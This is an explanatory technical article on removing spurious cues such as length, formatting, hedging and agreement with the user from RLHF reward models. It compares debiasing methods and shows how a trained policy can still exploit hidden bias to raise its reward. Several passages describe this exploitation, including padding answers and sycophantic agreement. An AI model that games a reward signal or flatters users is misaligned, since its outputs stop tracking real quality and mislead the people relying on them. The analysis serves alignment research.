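# Does removing known spurious cues from reward models eliminate them or merely hide them?

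## Reward models, spurious cues and what "removed" can mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates how good people would find the response, using a single number called the reward. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a group of methods for turning a language model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Annotators, who may be people or other AI systems, compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then use its scores to train the language model, called the policy, or to select among its responses.

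Reward models often score answers higher for length, a confident tone or agreement with the user, even when none of these makes the answer better. Developers have many ways to remove such a cue, and they commonly report success once the scores stop rising with it. That report can be true while the cue is still present inside the network, or while a policy trained on the scores still gains from it.

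### How comparisons become a score

Each training example consists of a prompt, a response that the annotator chose and a response that the annotator rejected. Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952 and whose use in RLHF Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that the annotator chooses A is

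P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores two responses to the same prompt, giving A 1.2 and B 0.4. The predicted probability that the annotator chose A is then σ(1.2 − 0.4), or about 69%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, so it is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs. This tends to raise the scores of chosen responses and lower those of rejected ones, and the largest adjustments come from the pairs where the prediction was most wrong.

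The loss contains no term for quality. Any feature that helps to predict which response won will lower it.

The loss also does not fix the level of the scores. Adding 5 to both scores in the example leaves the difference at 0.8. Since annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the loss either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that preference data determine the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and a score of 2 on another are therefore not really comparable, though people who test reward models often pool scores across prompts.

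The score itself comes from a simple piece of machinery. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the developer takes a language model and attaches a small linear layer, the reward head. The language model processes the prompt and the response together, and its final activations at the last token form a vector h, often with thousands of entries. This vector is the representation. The reward head multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results:

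r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

The network's information about the response can affect the score only through h, and the score depends only on the component of h along the weight vector w. Any change to h at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, so h can carry a great deal of information that has no effect on the reward.

### How developers use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Only the ranking among responses to the same prompt matters, and a larger N makes the selection stronger.

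The other main use is training. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that responses with high reward become more probable. Left to itself, this process can drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. The quantity to maximize is the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes it has a known form:

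new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β).

If the starting policy writes the two answers about the sky equally often, the advantage of 0.8 makes response A about five times as probable as response B with β = 0.5, and about three thousand times as probable with β = 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula explains why a small, steady credit for some cue can come to dominate what a policy writes. Rankings alone don't show how strongly the scores will affect the policy, because doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

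### Length as a spurious cue

A spurious cue is a feature of a response that predicts preference in the data but does not itself make the response better. Length is the standard example and the most thoroughly measured. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often always picking the longer response would identify the preferred one. This worked for 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, a set of human judgements on long answers to open questions; 59.6% on a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decide the winner; and 63.1% on RLCD, a set of dialogues with machine-made labels. Lamparth and colleagues cite estimates of about 57% for two other collections of human votes on chatbot answers.

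An imbalance of 56 to 63% is mild, since 50% would be no imbalance, but reward models amplify it, as Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning in Practice*. The evidence comes from Singhal and colleagues, who took sets of eight responses to the same prompt and computed the correlation between score and length within each set. The correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD. WebGPT had the weakest imbalance in its data but produced the reward model that relied most on length, so the size of a model's bias cannot be inferred from the imbalance in its data.

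Their explanation is that length is easy to learn and most of what annotators care about is hard to learn. When they tracked individual training pairs over several passes, the reward model's predictions on most pairs stayed close to undecided. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, followed length. Policy training then amplified this reliance on length. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens despite the KL penalty, and only 2% of the reward gain remained when they compared answers of similar length. On Stack Exchange, about half remained, so the effect varies widely between datasets.

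Those reward models date from 2023, and several newer ones are biased against length instead. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They found that several recent ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalized correct answers for being wordy, sometimes enough that a short wrong answer scored higher.

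### Why length is only partly spurious

It would be convenient if a good reward model simply ignored length. It can't, quite, because longer answers usually contain more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality of a response into desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the response, which tends to grow with length. They then had GPT-4 act as the judge. When they pasted the same response three times over, the length tripled and the information stayed the same, and the response won less than half of its comparisons with ordinary answers. When they asked for detailed responses, the win rate rose, and when they asked for concise ones it fell. The judge was rewarding what length usually brings along. (GPT-4 prompted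 as a judge is not a trained reward model, so the result does not show that reward models draw the same distinction.)

How much length matters also depends on the prompt. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a request to explain something "like I'm five", where users tend to want a full answer, with the question of what gives garlic its spice, where they want little beyond the answer. It reports that two debiasing methods that suppress length regardless of the prompt raised the error rate on length-sensitive pairs from 0.19 to about 0.45. But the paper sorts pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral by whether the chosen or the rejected response was longer, so any reward model that stops using length is bound to do worse on one group and better on the other. Overall accuracy also fell, from 0.62 to between 0.58 and 0.59, but accuracy here means agreement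 with annotators, which would also fall if length had swayed the annotators for no good reason. The case for legitimate length rests more on the examples, which are convincing enough, than on these numbers.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true reward does not, on average, vary with it once the prompt and all the other features on a list are held fixed. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on the list and on the set of responses used for the average. For example, length is spurious if the list includes how much information a response contains, because length then adds nothing further, but it is relevant if the list omits information, because length then stands in for it.

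Fein and colleagues set a practical target that is narrower than neutrality. They require that extra words alone not change the reward when the correctness of the answer is held fixed. A reward model that meets this standard may still give long answers higher scores on average, as long as those answers are better.

### Three claims about a removed cue

If a developer alters a reward model and says its length bias is gone, that could mean any of the following.

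- The *score claim*: on the audit data, a fixed set of prompts and responses used for testing, the scores no longer vary with length once quality is held fixed.
- The *representation claim*: length is no longer decodable from the representation, meaning that a probe, a small model trained to predict length from h, does no better than chance.
- The *policy claim*: a policy optimized against the reward, by best-of-N or by training, no longer exploits length to raise its score.

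A toy reward model shows how the score claim can be true while the representation claim is false. Let its representation have just two entries, q for the quality of the content and ℓ for length in hundreds of tokens, and let the head compute r = q + 0.5ℓ. A good answer of 100 tokens with q = 2 scores 2.5. A padded answer of 400 tokens with q = 1.5 scores 3.5 and wins. If the developer sets the weight on ℓ to zero, the scores become 2 and 1.5, the better answer wins, and the score claim holds on any audit data. The representation claim fails because ℓ is still in the representation, where a probe can recover it exactly. If someone later retrains the head on ordinary preference data, in which longer responses win more than half the time, the weight on ℓ can become positive again.

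In the same toy model, the policy claim holds. Padding does not raise the reward at any length, so neither best-of-N nor training favours it. A policy can therefore stop exploiting a cue that remains fully decodable. There are good reasons to leave the cue decodable. For example, a reward model needs to represent length to judge whether an answer kept to a fifty-word limit.

Fein and colleagues observe that some reward models encode the same bias along several directions, so cancelling one may leave others intact.

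The score claim can also hold while the policy claim fails, for instance when an audit pools data from different prompts. The data might contain two prompts, a factual question and a request for an essay, with two equally good responses to each.

| Prompt | Length (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 100 | 1.0 |
| Factual question | 200 | 2.0 |
| Essay request | 300 | 0.5 |
| Essay request | 400 | 1.5 |

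Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, and it picks the longer one for both the essay prompt and the factual question. Yet the correlation between length and score across all four responses is exactly zero, so a tester who looks at that number will report that the bias is gone. The pooled correlation is also not well defined, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. Adding 1 to both essay scores raises the pooled correlation from 0 to 0.8 but leaves every comparison within a prompt unchanged.

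Something similar happens outside toy examples. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models and had each choose the best of 64 responses to every prompt. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all prompts were pooled, but rose slightly within prompts, from 0.103 to 0.116. On four of the five models, the within-prompt correlation ended up negative, favouring shorter answers. These within-prompt correlations are modest, but the correction did not reduce the average length dependence that affects which response is chosen.

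A tester who measures the correlation within prompts avoids this mistake but can still miss a bias, because the policy may write responses outside the range of the audit data. Suppose that all audit responses have fewer than 400 tokens and that the score does not vary with length in that range, but rises by 0.2 for every 100 tokens beyond 400. A padded answer of 600 tokens then scores 0.4 higher than an equally good short one. If the starting policy writes such an answer once in a thousand attempts, and all its other answers score 0.4 lower, the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the padded answer by e^8, or roughly three thousand. After training, the policy pads about three answers in four, even though the tester's findings about the audit data were correct.

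Even if all three claims about length are true, a policy may stop padding its answers and start sounding more confident instead, because the reward model also rewards confidence. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The reward model could then be no better a guide to quality than before.

The score claim, that a debiased reward model's scores no longer vary with a known cue on the audit data, is the easiest to check. The question is how far it supports the other claims. If it holds, will a policy optimized against those scores avoid exploiting the cue? Does that depend on whether the cue can still be decoded from the reward model's representation? And if the policy does avoid exploiting it, have its answers improved, or has another cue replaced it?

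## Choosing an intervention and knowing what it leaves in place

Developers have tried to remove cues at every stage of reward modelling: the preference data, the training objective, the activations, the reward head and the final score. An intervention leaves the earlier stages unchanged. For example, a score corrected for length still comes from a network that computes length, whereas new training data can in principle change the whole network. Interventions close to the score also require the fewest resources and are the easiest to analyse.

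### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is a length penalty. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) uses one as a baseline, subtracting 0.001 from the score for every character. In the toy reward model r = q + 0.5ℓ, where q is quality and ℓ is length in hundreds of tokens, subtracting 0.5 per hundred tokens leaves exactly q. A length penalty works this well only if the developer knows the slope, here 0.5, and the slope is the same everywhere. For the recent reward models that already give lower scores to wordy answers, a length penalty makes the bias worse.

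Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed penalty with a fitted curve. They treat a score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length, and they estimate the bias with locally weighted regression (LOESS). For each length, LOESS fits a line to the scores of responses of similar length, weighting the nearest most heavily, and the line gives the expected score. Subtracting this from a response's actual score shows how far the response scores above or below what is expected for its length. The developer doesn't need to know the size or sign of the bias.

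The calibration treats every association between length and score as bias, so if longer answers tend to be better, it also subtracts some of the score they earned for quality. It also fits one curve to the responses to all prompts. In the earlier example of two factual answers and two essays, a straight line fitted to all four points is flat. Subtracting it lowers every score equally, so the longer answer still wins on both prompts. A LOESS curve can bend, but it still compares responses of similar length across different prompts, whereas best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues found that this correction nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between reward and length but did not reduce the average correlation within prompts.

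Shinoda and colleagues tested both corrections on FsfairX, a reward model with a strong preference for length. They used pairs of answers from RewardBench, a general test of reward models. When the better answer was shorter, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% with the penalty and to 86.0% with LOESS. When it was longer, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.5% with either correction. Both corrections are worth making on this model, since the gain is more than four times the loss. On a second reward model, which had little length bias to begin with, neither correction changed overall accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

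Results are less favourable on RM-Bench, which presents each answer in several styles. Its Hard pairs set a plainer correct answer against a more elaborate wrong one, its Easy pairs do the reverse, and its Normal pairs match the styles. LOESS raised FsfairX's accuracy on Hard pairs from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered it on Easy pairs from 88.4% to 59.6%, leaving overall accuracy at 71.3%. The reward model went from favouring elaborate answers to favouring plain ones, about half as strongly. Testing only on Hard pairs would have shown a gain of 30 points.

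### Editing the reward head

A score correction needs a number for the cue, which is easy for length and hard for something like hedging. Fein and colleagues instead looked for the cue in the representation h. They collected pairs of responses that differ in the cue and took the difference between the two average representations. For length, they paired correct answers to school mathematics problems with wordier rewrites of the same answers. For hedging, they paired "The answer is …" with a version that began "I'm not entirely sure". Scaled to length one, the difference gives a direction p. They then removed from each representation its component along p:

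h′ = h − p(p·h).

This sounds like removing the cue from the network's last layer. With a linear head, though, it amounts to something more modest. The reward is the dot product of h′ with the weight vector w, plus a constant. Since p·h and w·p are just numbers, the terms can be regrouped:

w·h′ = w·h − (w·p)(p·h) = (w − p(p·w))·h.

The left side applies the old head to the edited representation, while the right side applies a new head, w − p(p·w), to the original representation. Both give every possible response the same score, so no test of the scores can tell them apart. The same holds for removing several directions at once, provided they are at right angles to one another, as Fein and colleagues make them. It also holds for LEACE, a concept-erasure method with guarantees against linear probes, if a developer applies it at the last layer, though the two sets of scores may then differ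 by a constant.

Projecting a direction out of a reward model's last layer is therefore equivalent to changing only the weights in its head. The rest of the network encodes the cue as before, so a probe on h, the activations before projection, can recover length exactly as easily as it could before the edit. Only a probe on h′, the projected activations, can show a difference, and the developer never has to compute h′.

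The edit's effect on the scores depends on how cleanly p isolates the cue. In the toy model, h = (q, ℓ) and w = (1, 0.5). If p points only along length, p = (0, 1), the new head is (1, 0) and the score depends only on quality. But if the long responses used to find p were also better, so that p = (0.6, 0.8), then w·p = 1 and the new head is (0.4, −0.3). The edit has removed exactly the direction it was meant to remove, but the reward model is overcorrected, because it now gives quality less than half its former weight and penalizes length. An answer of 400 tokens with q = 3 scores 0, while an answer of 100 tokens with q = 2 scores 0.5.

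Using rewrites of the same answer guards against this, and it seems to have worked for length. Before the edit, AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models, preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 56% of the time when it was wordy. After the edit, the figures were 82% and 76%. An older model based on DeBERTa had picked wordy correct answers 84% of the time and concise ones 50% of the time, but after the edit it picked both about 46% of the time. Its apparent skill on wordy answers had been length bias, and it had no underlying ability to recognize correct answers.

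The method also worked for hedging. Adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points before the edit and by at most 2 points after it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer general benchmark, stayed at 70.1% after the hedging edit and was 69.3% after the length edit.

For agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues built a direction that separates answers which repeat the user's suggestion from answers which don't. Removing it made most of the models somewhat less likely to adopt a wrong suggestion, but often much less likely to adopt a right one. On mathematics problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse on both counts. Its rate of adopting wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%, and its rate of adopting right suggestions that would have corrected its own mistake fell from 96% to 28%. A reward model should favor agreement with a user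 who is right. The direction evidently captures both this useful agreement and flattery, so removing it can't remove the flattery alone.

### What zero covariance guarantees

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit the head explicitly and choose the direction by a different rule. They train a small encoder on the reward model's activations and reserve one of its coordinates for each of seven cues: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They train each coordinate on measured differences between responses, such as word counts, and in most cases also on rewrites that add or remove the cue.

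Let z be the coordinate for length. For each entry of h, Liu and colleagues compute its covariance with z over the training responses, and they collect these covariances in a vector C. The edited head is

w(λ) = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C,

where λ sets the strength of the edit. The covariance of a weighted sum with z is the weighted sum of the covariances, so

Cov(w(λ)·h, z) = w(λ)·C = (1 − λ)(w·C).

At full strength (λ = 1), the covariance between the score and the estimated length coordinate is exactly zero on the data used to compute C, ignoring a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. This guarantee is easy to overinterpret, since it covers only that covariance on that data.

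Zero covariance rules out only a linear trend. Suppose a third of the responses are short, a third medium and a third long, with z equal to −1, 0 and 1, and their scores after the edit are 1, 0 and 1. The covariance is zero because the short and long responses cancel. Yet z completely determines the score, and a policy that writes medium answers gains a full point by padding them. A linear head will produce this pattern whenever it gives weight to an entry of h that responds similarly to very short and very long answers, and a deep network can easily contain such an entry.

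The coordinate is also only an estimate of the cue. On held-out pairs, the coordinates had an average correlation of 0.55 with their intended cues. A score that is uncorrelated with such a coordinate can still correlate with the cue itself, by as much as √(1 − 0.55²), or about 0.84. Nothing suggests that the edited models come near this limit, but the guarantee does not exclude it. Because C pools responses to different prompts, a zero overall can also hide a preference for length within each prompt, as it can with LOESS.

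In practice, the edit often isn't at full strength either. For each cue, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points. Because the change in scores is proportional to λ, they end up with the largest λ they tried that stays within the accuracy limit. That need not be 1, the value that removes all of the covariance. At λ = 0.5, half of the covariance remains, and at λ = 1.5 it would be half its original size, with the opposite sign.

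For a new dataset, the method ranks the seven cues without preference labels, using how strongly the scores vary with each cue's coordinate and how much each edit would change the scores. The main version combines up to four edits. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, by 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and by 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench, which covers seven superficial cues. Two baselines that fine-tuned the reward models on additional pairs gained between 2.0 and 4.8 points.

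The largest of these gains is the hardest to interpret. Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 human votes in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always scored the shorter response higher would therefore get 100%. The rise from 33% to 51% shows that the edited models give less credit for length or formatting, but an edit that made them penalize long answers would also raise the figure. The 2-point limit on lost accuracy partly guards against this.

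In one comparison, they replaced C with the direction that their encoder uses to write the cue back into the representation. The gains from a single edit shrank from 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points to about half a point on each of the three tests. A developer whose method starts by locating a direction that represents a cue therefore still does not know how the head comes to reward it. The head may pick up the cue through many other entries of h that vary with it.

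### Editing activations deeper in the network

An edit to an earlier layer generally can't be reproduced by changing the head, because the layers in between process the altered activations nonlinearly. Such an edit could keep a cue from reaching the last representation if it blocks every path the cue takes.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders for this. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as the double asterisks that mark bold text. Sun and colleagues generated 500 answers, each with and without Markdown formatting, and looked for features whose activation rose strongly and consistently with the formatting. They kept the top ten, all from the first ten layers. When the reward model scores a response, SteerRM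 sets these features to zero, reconstructs the activations without them and passes the result to the next layer, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

Across six reward models, SteerRM raised accuracy by 7.3 points on Hard pairs but lowered it by 5.1 on Easy pairs and 1.0 on Normal pairs. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on Easy and Hard pairs, and SteerRM narrowed the gap between them from about 42 points to about 30. Length may account for much of the remaining gap, since RM-Bench varies length along with formatting and SteerRM targets only formatting. Some of the gap may also come from formatting that reaches the reward head through features outside the chosen ten.

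Suppressing the same ten features does not work for every model. When Sun and colleagues suppressed features in Tulu that they had identified on another reward model, Tulu's accuracy rose from 34% to 62% on Hard pairs but fell from 92% to 54% on Easy pairs. Tulu went from strongly favouring style to mildly disfavouring it, and its overall accuracy dropped by more than 6 points.

Sun and colleagues also argue that effective debiasing requires sparse features. As evidence, they tested a simpler edit that subtracts, at each chosen layer, the average difference between the activations for formatted and plain versions. It lowered average accuracy to between 48% and 60%, not far from chance. But this test doesn't support so broad a claim, because the simpler edit subtracts the same vector from every response, including plain ones with no formatting to remove. At the last layer this would shift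 all scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged, and in earlier layers it gives the rest of the network inputs unlike any it had in training. A projection removes only as much of a direction as a response contains. Fein and colleagues lost very little accuracy with projections, although they applied them only at the last layer, where less of the network remains to be disrupted.

Shinoda and colleagues work with individual neurons, so they need no dictionary of features. On 500 examples, they correlated every neuron's activation with five cues: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each cue, they took the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations and fixed each neuron's activation at its median. If a cue affects the reward only through these neurons, holding them constant removes its effect, and any remaining difference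 in reward between two responses comes from everything else.

The condition is hard to meet, because the edit covers 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model and 0.085% in the other, and the rest can still carry the cue. The effects were accordingly small. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 45.7% to 47.6% in the first model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% in the second. When the second model was used to choose between answers for a new preference dataset, the longer answer won 63.2% of the time without the edit and 63.4% with it. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their method avoids the losses on Easy pairs caused by a length penalty or LOESS. For the second model at least, this is most likely because the edit changed very little.

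In both papers, most of the features or neurons tied to these cues were in early layers. This makes sense, since asterisks and paragraph breaks appear directly in the tokens. Many later layers can therefore combine a cue with other information before an edit at the head can act on it.

### Training the reward model against a cue

All the methods so far start from a finished reward model. A developer who is willing to train one can change the objective instead. ODIN, a method from 2024, adds heads to the reward model to separate length from the rest of the reward, and penalizes the correlation between the two. The representation must still encode length, because the length head depends on that information. Like zero covariance, a penalty on correlation misses nonlinear dependence.

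Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, address that weakness by replacing correlation with mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are fully independent. Their training objective is to maximize

I(preference; responses) − λ I(preference; cue),

where the preference is the reward model's own prediction of which response wins, and λ here sets the weight of the penalty. Maximizing the first term turns out to mean minimizing the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For the second term they use a chain of bounds. The prediction depends on the responses only through the representation, so it cannot contain more information about the cue than the representation does. To estimate how much the representation contains, they train a small classifier alongside the reward model. For length, it looks at the difference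 between the representations of the two responses and predicts which response is longer. In each training step the classifier first gets better at this, and then the reward model changes so as to make it harder.

Unlike an edit of the head, this method acts on the representation itself. If the penalty really reached zero, no classifier could tell from the difference between the two representations which response was longer. But the estimate is a reliable upper bound only if the classifier is close to optimal, and this one has just two layers. The penalty also competes with the preference loss, so training balances the two. And it applies only to the last layer, so earlier layers can still compute length.

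Debiasing only slightly reduced the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench, from 0.533 for an ordinary reward model to 0.468. This was the lowest correlation among the methods compared, but most of it remained, even though the paper's title refers to elimination. These figures need some caution because they compare responses across prompts. The debiased reward model was still more useful, as policies trained with it averaged 3.4 points above the baseline on nine benchmarks.

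The method did far better on cues that the researchers had planted by adding a small number of pairs to a preference dataset. In each pair, a bold or list-formatted version of an answer beat the plain version. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, while the debiased one preferred them 51.2% and 52.0% of the time, close to the ideal of 50%. Accuracy on RewardBench rose on three of its four parts and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the other. The method probably removed the planted cues so thoroughly because they were unrelated to quality by construction. Length is entangled with the information in an answer, and training on the preference loss pushes the model to keep relying on it.

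Li and colleagues also planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 40% of a dataset's responses, mostly in the preferred ones. When they added it to the worse answer in test pairs, the ordinary reward model chose the better answer 82.6% of the time and theirs did so 88.6% of the time. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the whole representation without naming any cue, reached 87.2%, so the developer gained little by naming this cue.

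In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that training can remove a cue nobody has named, under certain conditions. They assume that hidden factors generate each text, some of them spurious, and they train the reward model only on the factors that are not. If the developer can measure the cue, their theorem shows how to recover all the factors that are statistically independent of it, provided the cue influences the remaining factors strongly enough. This rule is too strict for length, because the amount of information in an answer is not independent of its length, so the method would discard it too.

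If the developer has no measure of the cue, the theorem relies on differences between annotators. It recovers the factors that all annotators respond to and treats them as legitimate, which works only if no spurious factor influences every annotator. Individual quirks would be excluded, but a shared preference for long or confident answers would be treated as part of what people value. The cues that cause the most trouble in reward models are probably shared in this way.

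### Changing the training data

If a reward model learns a bias from its data, the obvious remedy is to fix the data. In the experiment with planted formatting, misleading pairs made up only about 2% of the dataset, yet they made the reward model choose bold text or lists roughly nine times in ten. When Li and colleagues trained without those pairs, the preference disappeared, with both rates near 50% (49.0% for bold, 52.5% for lists). So filtering works if it catches nearly every misleading pair, and here the researchers knew which pairs to remove because they had written them. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by 4 to 8 points on each of its four parts, which is surprising if the filter removed only pairs that carried no information about quality.

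Natural data are harder to balance. In the dataset for Li and colleagues' length experiment, the preferred responses averaged 84 tokens shorter than the rejected ones, yet the ordinary reward model trained on it still produced the correlation of 0.533. A few very long rejected answers could account for the average difference, and some of the correlation may reflect real content. Even so, training on data that seem to favor shorter responses does not guarantee that the reward model will favor them.

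The largest effort of this kind is Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers used human and machine labour to select 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. The models are among the most robust to length and formatting on RM-Bench. Three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested are from this series, and all three overcorrect for length. They were 8 to 14 points less accurate when the correct answer was wordy than when it was concise. The curators reduced a known bias by selecting against it, but their procedure had no criterion for when to stop.

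Wang and colleagues keep all the pairs and change how much each one counts. Their method, patterning, starts by training a reward model in the ordinary way. They then sample many settings of the weights close to the trained ones that fit the data about equally well, and record for each setting the loss on every training pair and on every split of RM-Bench. If the settings that do well on some training pair also tend to do well on Hard pairs, then giving that training pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The susceptibility of a split to a training pair expresses this as a number:

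susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the training pair − average training loss).

A negative value means that giving the pair more weight lowers the split's loss. Wang and colleagues use these values for all splits and pairs to solve for the weights that would, to a first approximation, lower the loss on Hard pairs and raise it on Easy pairs. Retraining on the reweighted data raised accuracy on Hard pairs by about 14 points and lowered it on Easy pairs by about the same amount.

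The developer needs a benchmark on which the cue does harm, but doesn't have to describe the cue. Side effects can also be traced, because each weight belongs to a particular pair of responses. When the new reward model did worse on some safety prompts, Wang and colleagues traced most of the loss to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation. Weights computed on a 9-billion-parameter model also worked for the 2-billion and 27-billion versions, which suggests that the weights reflect something about the data and not just about one network.

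Patterning doesn't determine how the retrained network achieves the new losses. The network may have stopped relying on formatting, or it may have learned an opposing preference for plain answers that offsets the old one on RM-Bench but might not elsewhere. The same is true of curated data. Retraining can change every part of the network, but neither method requires any particular part to change. Retraining also starts from a language model that already represents length and formatting.

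### The options side by side

| Intervention | Where the cue can remain | Cost | Must the developer name the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score correction (length penalty, LOESS) | The entire network, and comparisons within a prompt | Almost none | Yes, and measure it as a number |
| Head edit (difference of means, BiasReducer) | The representation and all earlier layers; other directions or nonlinear dependence in the score | Contrasting responses, or an encoder for each reward model; no extra work when scoring | Yes; BiasReducer chooses from a list of seven |
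| Activation edit (SteerRM, neuron suppression) | Features or neurons outside the chosen set | A suitable sparse autoencoder, or a search for the right neurons; extra work for each response | Yes |
| Penalty during training (ODIN, information-theoretic debiasing) | Earlier layers, and whatever the penalty fails to detect | Training a reward model | Yes |
| Training on recovered factors (Ng and colleagues) | Without a named cue, any bias that all annotators share | Two stages of training | Not if annotators differ enough in their biases |
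| Data curation (Skywork-Reward-V2) | Anywhere in the network | Millions of pairs and much labour | Usually, since curators select against biases they know |
| Data reweighting (patterning) | Anywhere in the network | Sampling around the trained weights, then retraining | No, but a benchmark must expose it |

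## Testing the scores on controlled pairs

The first test for a debiased reward model uses controlled pairs. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt, and the tester controls which one has more of the cue. The model passes if it picks the correct response equally often whichever response has more of the cue. Comparing responses to the same prompt cancels out the arbitrary constant that preference training leaves in each prompt's scores.

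### How RM-Bench builds its splits

Several of the debiasing methods above were tested on *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of such pairs. It has about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses. For the knowledge prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct answer, and human annotators checked that the error was there. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept a right one and a wrong one. For safety prompts, the better response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that only sounds alarming.

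GPT-4o's answers tend to be detailed and full of Markdown formatting. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to produce a detailed plain version, and summarized that to produce a concise one. Each prompt has three versions of the correct response and three of the incorrect one, which make nine pairs. The correct response is more elaborate in three pairs (the Easy split), plainer in three (the Hard split) and matched in style in three (the Normal split).

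In one of their examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, above the correct sentence's score.

A small model shows how to read the three accuracies together. Let m be the margin by which the reward model prefers the correct response on content alone, and b the credit it gives for the more elaborate style. The correct response then wins if

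m + b·d > 0,

where d is 1 on Easy pairs, 0 on Normal pairs and −1 on Hard pairs. With five prompts whose margins are −1, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, the accuracies are:

| Credit for style | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1.25 | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| b = 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| b = −1.25 | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| b = 1.25 on half the prompts, −1.25 on the rest | 70% | 80% | 70% |

(In the last row each margin occurs twice, once with each value of b.)

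Removing the credit for style raises Hard accuracy by 40 points and lowers Easy accuracy by 20, although the reward model scores content exactly as before. The 20 points lost on Easy pairs came from style, so losing them is not damage. Hard accuracy is highest when the model is overcorrected, so it's a poor measure of success by itself. If style has no effect, Easy and Hard accuracy should both equal Normal accuracy, so it isn't enough for them to equal each other.

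A gain in Hard accuracy can be misleading on its own. Sun and colleagues compared SteerRM with a simpler edit that subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations. On one Skywork reward model, this baseline raised Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%, a far larger gain than SteerRM's. But Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% and Normal accuracy from 74.9% to 54.0%. The edited model usually scored the plain answer higher whether or not it was correct, and it did little better than chance when the styles matched. Liu and colleagues report only Hard accuracy for BiasReducer in their main results, so those results don't show how its Easy and Normal accuracy changed.

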